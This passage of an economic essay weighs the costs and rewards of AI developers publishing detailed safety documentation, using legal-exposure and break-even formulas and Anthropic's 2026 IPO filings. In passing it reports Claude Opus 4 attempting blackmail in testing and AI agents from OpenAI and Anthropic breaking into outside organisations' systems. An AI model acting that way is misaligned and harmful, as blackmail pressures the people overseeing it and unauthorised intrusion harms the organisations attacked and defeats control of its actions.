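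Later results were more modest. Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) studied similar programmes at a group of Massachusetts hospitals. Some hospitals had fewer new claims and lower legal costs than expected from earlier trends, others showed no clear change, and none did worse. At the least, admitting errors in this way doesn't seem to have caused the surge in lawsuits that hospitals expected.

Most patients harmed by a medical error never sue, often because they don't know about the error, so there was good reason to expect more lawsuits when hospitals began disclosing errors. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2007) simulated the effect of telling every such patient and predicted that claims would probably rise. Suppose a hospital's mistakes harm 100 patients and three of them sue. If disclosure leads half of those three to drop the matter but 4% of the other 97 to sue, the hospital will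 face between five and six lawsuits instead of three. The real disclosure programmes probably avoided this because the hospitals offered money along with the news and settled cases before they reached court.

A system card lacks those features. It goes to the public instead of to the people harmed, offers those people nothing, and often appears before anyone has been hurt. The closer match is a developer that notifies an organisation its AI agent has broken into and pays for the damage. OpenAI did notify the organisations affected, but a state attorney general is in a different position from a patient who wants an explanation and a settlement.

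### Does publishing more help the other side?

Developers have some reason to fear that regulators and plaintiffs will use what they publish against them. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's findings to argue that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and the SB 53 accusations quote the company's frameworks line by line. A published finding can also show plaintiffs and insurers that a company knew about a danger.

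Keeping a finding private doesn't make it safe, however, since investigators can subpoena internal records and employees can leak them. Say that publishing an awkward finding would add L to a developer's expected legal costs. If the developer stays silent, there is a chance s that the finding comes out anyway, and it will then pay L plus a further amount H for having hidden it. Publishing is the cheaper choice if

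s > L / (L + H)

If L is $10 million and H is $30 million, the developer should publish if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%. After a public incident, when investigators are already asking questions, the chance is probably well above 25%. For an obscure test result on a model that nobody has complained about, it may be close to zero. Developers therefore have a legal incentive to report fully after an incident but say little beforehand, when a warning would be most useful.

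The estimate of L also depends on the kind of statement the developer makes. A promise to monitor every test becomes a liability as soon as one test goes unmonitored. A published finding that monitoring sometimes fails is evidence that the company knew, but it also makes deception harder to prove, because the company disclosed the problem. Bonta's deception claim is strong where OpenAI's later findings contradict its assurances. If OpenAI had published the same findings earlier and left out the assurances, his deception case would have been weaker, though he could still have argued that the company was reckless to keep testing.

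## Are the rewards large enough to offset the costs?

For a large developer, the biggest cost of detailed documentation is probably launch delay, if the documents cause any, rather than legal exposure. Delaying an ordinary release by a week could cost about $48 million in sales, more than any plausible savings on insurance and staff. A sales increase of less than 0.1% would make up the difference, but nobody has shown that documentation increases sales at all.

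### What thorough documents cost

This comparison covers only the extra rewards and costs of writing a detailed document instead of a thin one. It excludes testing that the developer would do anyway. The remaining costs are staff time, launch delays, disclosing unflattering findings and helping competitors.

Staff time is the easiest cost to estimate. A laboratory that needs the equivalent of five full-time researchers to write six detailed cards a year would spend $5 million on them, at $1 million per person in pay and overheads. It would spend some of that even if the cards were less detailed.

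Safety work as a whole costs far more than writing the cards. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (The Indian Express, 2026, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*). If half of that went on research and the sample week was typical, safety work uses about $540 million of computing a year, roughly a hundred times the cost of writing the cards. Safety tests count as a cost of documentation only if the developer runs them solely because readers expect to see the results.

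The cost of publishing unflattering findings is harder to estimate. Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail had no visible effect on sales, but a finding that put off customers who account for 0.1% of a developer's $50 billion in annual revenue would cost it $50 million a year. Findings can also be used in lawsuits, and California's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on OpenAI's own research. In another lawsuit, a coalition of advocacy groups alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Published risk reports could serve as evidence in such a case.

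Competitors can copy the design of a test from a system card, or learn which safeguards failed, but this may not do much harm to the developer that published it. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. If so, Anthropic gains a little whenever a rival borrows a good safety test. It would lose more by revealing how it trains its models, but a safety document doesn't have to include that.

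### Does documentation delay launches?

The delays that developers have explained in public came from security and safety problems rather than from documentation. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic put off the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises after its models got into real systems. OpenAI held back a new model in September after it did badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Both companies would presumably have faced these delays even if they had published nothing.

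Developers have also released models before publishing their safety documentation, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI did with Grok 4. California now requires large developers to publish a report with each new model, but the report can be short. A developer could therefore publish a short report at launch and a full one later, although early customers would then choose without the full report.

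Writing safety documentation delays a launch only if it is the last job to finish. Suppose a developer has completed its final tests and needs ten more days to prepare servers, set prices and brief its cloud partners. Its staff drafted the background and methods during testing, but they still have to add the last results, check them and redact sensitive passages. If that takes eight days, the launch goes ahead on time, but if it takes fourteen, the launch slips by four days.

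Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. The overlap lets staff write up one model while another is still in training. But the same researchers may have to do both jobs, and the head of an Anthropic alignment team has complained that safety teams have to sprint.

Writing can also cause delays by exposing gaps in the testing. An author who can't explain a result may ask for another run, which takes days. That delay can be useful, because the second run might find a real problem. Developers rarely say how many days their cards add, so any estimate of the cost has to use a range of delays.

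### The sales needed to break even

Suppose a developer has a run rate of $50 billion (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) and a new model would raise its revenue by 5%, or $2.5 billion a year. If documentation delayed the release by a week and the developer never made up the lost sales, it would lose about $48 million in revenue.

If good documentation earned a 20% discount on a $5 million insurance premium, it would save $1 million a year. If it also led twenty fewer people to leave each year, and replacing each of them would have cost $500,000, it would save another $10 million a year. Both assumptions are generous, since nobody has publicly shown either effect.

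The $48 million in lost sales can't be compared directly with the savings, because the developer would have spent part of it on running the model. Rolfes estimates that a flagship model priced at $25 per million output tokens costs $6 to $8 to run, which is a gross margin of about 70%. The lost week therefore reduces profit by about $34 million. Adding $5 million for staff time and subtracting the $11 million of savings leaves a shortfall of about $28 million. At the same margin, the developer needs about $40 million in extra enterprise sales a year to cover the shortfall, or 0.08% of its revenue.

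The general formula is

x = (u · d · s) / 52 + (W − B) / (m · R)

where x is the extra sales needed, as a share of revenue. The release would raise revenue by u, d is the total delay over the year in weeks, and s is the share of the delayed sales that the developer never recovers. W is the cost of writing, B is the savings on insurance and staff, m is the profit margin and R is annual revenue. The table changes one assumption at a time.

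| Change to the example | Extra sales needed per year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $40 million | 0.08% |
| Documentation causes no delay | None, since savings exceed costs by $6 million | 0% |
| Customers make three quarters of the delayed purchases later | $3 million | Under 0.01% |
| Six releases a year, each a week late | $280 million | 0.56% |
| The release raises revenue by 20% | $184 million | 0.37% |
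| No savings on insurance or staff | $55 million | 0.11% |
| Writing costs $25 million | $68 million | 0.14% |
| Profit margin of 40% | $33 million | 0.07% |

The result depends mainly on how long releases are delayed. With no delay, even small savings would cover the cost of the documents. If every release is delayed by a week, the developer needs seven times as much extra revenue as in the original example. The insurance discount, the retention figure and the margin have little effect.

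A major release may raise revenue by more than 5%. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If two new models had caused all of that growth, each would have raised revenue by about a fifth. That is a high estimate, because some of the growth must have come from customers still adopting older models. If six releases of that size each came out a week late in a year, making up for the delays would take $1.1 billion of extra sales, or 2.3% of revenue.

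What customers do while they wait also affects how many sales the developer loses for good. In the first half of 2026, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who paid by usage. Many of them would keep using the old model and do the harder work a week later, so the developer would lose little. But a company that picked a rival's model for a new application that week might stay with it for a year or more because switching takes work, so a week's delay could cost the developer more than a week's sales.

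If every developer had to wait a week, customers couldn't switch to a rival, and most sales would only be postponed. A documentation rule for all developers would therefore cost each one less than if it documented voluntarily and its rivals did not. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety levels increase investment in safety, but strict ones cut profits, which might slow adoption or cause the provider to leave the market.

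### Would anyone notice the extra sales?

The developer in the example could close its gap with forty more customers that each spend $1 million a year. Anthropic had more than 1,900 customers that spent at least that much in the year to September, so a company like it would have to win or keep about 2% more such customers. This seems possible if some security teams reject developers whose documents they think lack detail.

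A gain of 0.08% is too small to detect with any existing data. Surveys of corporate buyers have margins of error of several percentage points, dozens of times larger than the gain. A loss of the same size would be just as hard to detect. If candour reduced revenue by that much, the developer would need to win twice as much new business to break even.

To justify the cost of safety documents, a large developer only has to believe that they win slightly more customers than they lose. The evidence doesn't establish even that, because buyers so far seem to have been indifferent to both missing documents and alarming ones.

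Small developers would find it harder to recover the costs. A company with $500 million in revenue that wrote equally long cards would spend the same $5 million on staff, although a week's delay would cost it only about $480,000 in sales. Ignoring any savings, it would need 1.5% more revenue to break even, about fourteen times the 0.11% that the large developer needs. But customers know least about small developers, so a credible report could help these companies most. They might do better with a shorter document and an outside audit.

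### What Anthropic told its investors

In the draft prospectus for its November 2026 initial public offering, Anthropic wrote that it believes building trustworthy AI is a collective responsibility and "that the market will reward it". But Wang and Soni, who reviewed the draft for Reuters, report that Anthropic also called the returns on its safety investments unclear. It described the work as "resource-intensive" and didn't say how much it spends. It did say clearly that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue.

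In the public version of its S-1, Anthropic warned that stronger safeguards can delay new models and weaken its competitive position, according to The Indian Express. It also warned that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and results (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, so these warnings don't show which danger Anthropic considers larger. They also concern safety work as a whole, of which system cards are a small part.

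Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of $33.24 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps charging these customers while it investigates them, so stricter enforcement would cost it money. Usage restrictions may therefore be much more expensive for a developer than the documents that describe them.

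Anthropic disclosed 93 pages of risk factors and still priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had set a week earlier. They opened at $111.50. This is some evidence that a developer can describe alarming risks without losing access to capital, at least when its revenue is growing as fast as Anthropic's. It isn't evidence that the description attracted investors. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June with a much shorter risk section, and its shares also opened above their offer price, at $150 against $135.

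Some investors did worry about the models' behaviour. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to grow. Safety documentation could help an investor like him estimate that risk, but reducing it would require safer models.

Anthropic could keep publishing long cards even if the cards lost money. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes, and a trust elects four of its seven directors, so outside shareholders can't force it to cut costs. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to pace the company's training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But after reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz thought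 that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety and had no plan to slow down on its own.

### Insurance against a rare scandal

People who favour detailed documentation can reply that its main return is protection against a rare scandal, which a calculation for an ordinary year leaves out. This is a reasonable argument. Fire insurance also loses money for most of the people who buy it. The yearly value of the protection could be written as

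value = Δp · L + p · ΔL

where Δp is the amount by which documentation lowers the yearly chance of a scandal, and L is what a scandal would cost shareholders. The remaining chance of a scandal is p, and ΔL is the amount by which documentation reduces the damage if one happens.

At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and restricted shares. A serious scandal that wiped out a tenth of that would cause a loss of $150 billion. If documentation lowered the annual chance of such a scandal from 2% to 1.9%, it would prevent an expected loss of $150 million a year, more than five times the $28 million shortfall in the example. Preventing one such scandal about every 5,400 years would be enough to cover the shortfall.

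That makes the argument hard to refute, but the same calculation would justify almost any other precaution that costs $28 million, so documentation has to compete with them. For the same money, a developer could hire 28 more engineers at $1 million each to watch its agents during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both published long system cards, and models from both broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026. Better monitoring would probably have done more to prevent this than better documents.

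Documentation can still lower the chance of a scandal if writing the card makes staff run a test they would have skipped. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by The New Republic, warns that the company may discover a model's capabilities only after release and have to withdraw, retrain or modify it "at significant expense". Having a model off the market for a day costs at least as much as delaying its launch by a day, so one extra day of checking before launch pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a 50-day withdrawal by two percentage points. This estimate doesn't require guessing how the share price would react.

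Documentation could reduce or increase the damage from a scandal. If the chance of a scandal is 2% a year and a record of candour would reduce the loss by 1%, documentation is worth $30 million a year. It would cost the same amount if the loss grew by 1% because prosecutors used the documents to show that the company had known about the danger. The experience of hospitals that admitted their mistakes suggests a smaller loss, while California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests a larger one.

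A developer also can't protect itself from its rivals' scandals. Suppose that four developers are each responsible for a quarter of the 2% risk, and that a scandal at any one of them costs each of them $150 billion. If one developer's documentation cut its own risk by a tenth, the total risk would fall by 0.05 percentage points, which would be worth $75 million a year to that developer. Its three rivals would together gain $225 million a year without doing anything. Each developer therefore has a reason to spend less on documentation than would be best for all four.

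The assumed loss of $150 billion may be too high for the kind of scandal that has happened so far. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the quarter when it disclosed break-ins by its models, and it sold its shares above the expected range in November. The publicly visible costs are a formal demand for information from the Federal Trade Commission, the suspended tests and the delays. An incident that killed many people at once could cost far more.

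Share prices may eventually provide better estimates. Anthropic and SpaceX are both now listed, so after each safety incident researchers could compare the fall in the developer's share price with the market's movement that day, then check whether better-documented developers lose less. One percent of Anthropic's value is $15 billion, so even a small difference would be worth far more than the documents cost. But new technology shares often move by several percent in a day for no obvious reason, and SpaceX's price depends on its rockets and satellites as well as its AI. A reliable answer would probably require dozens of incidents.
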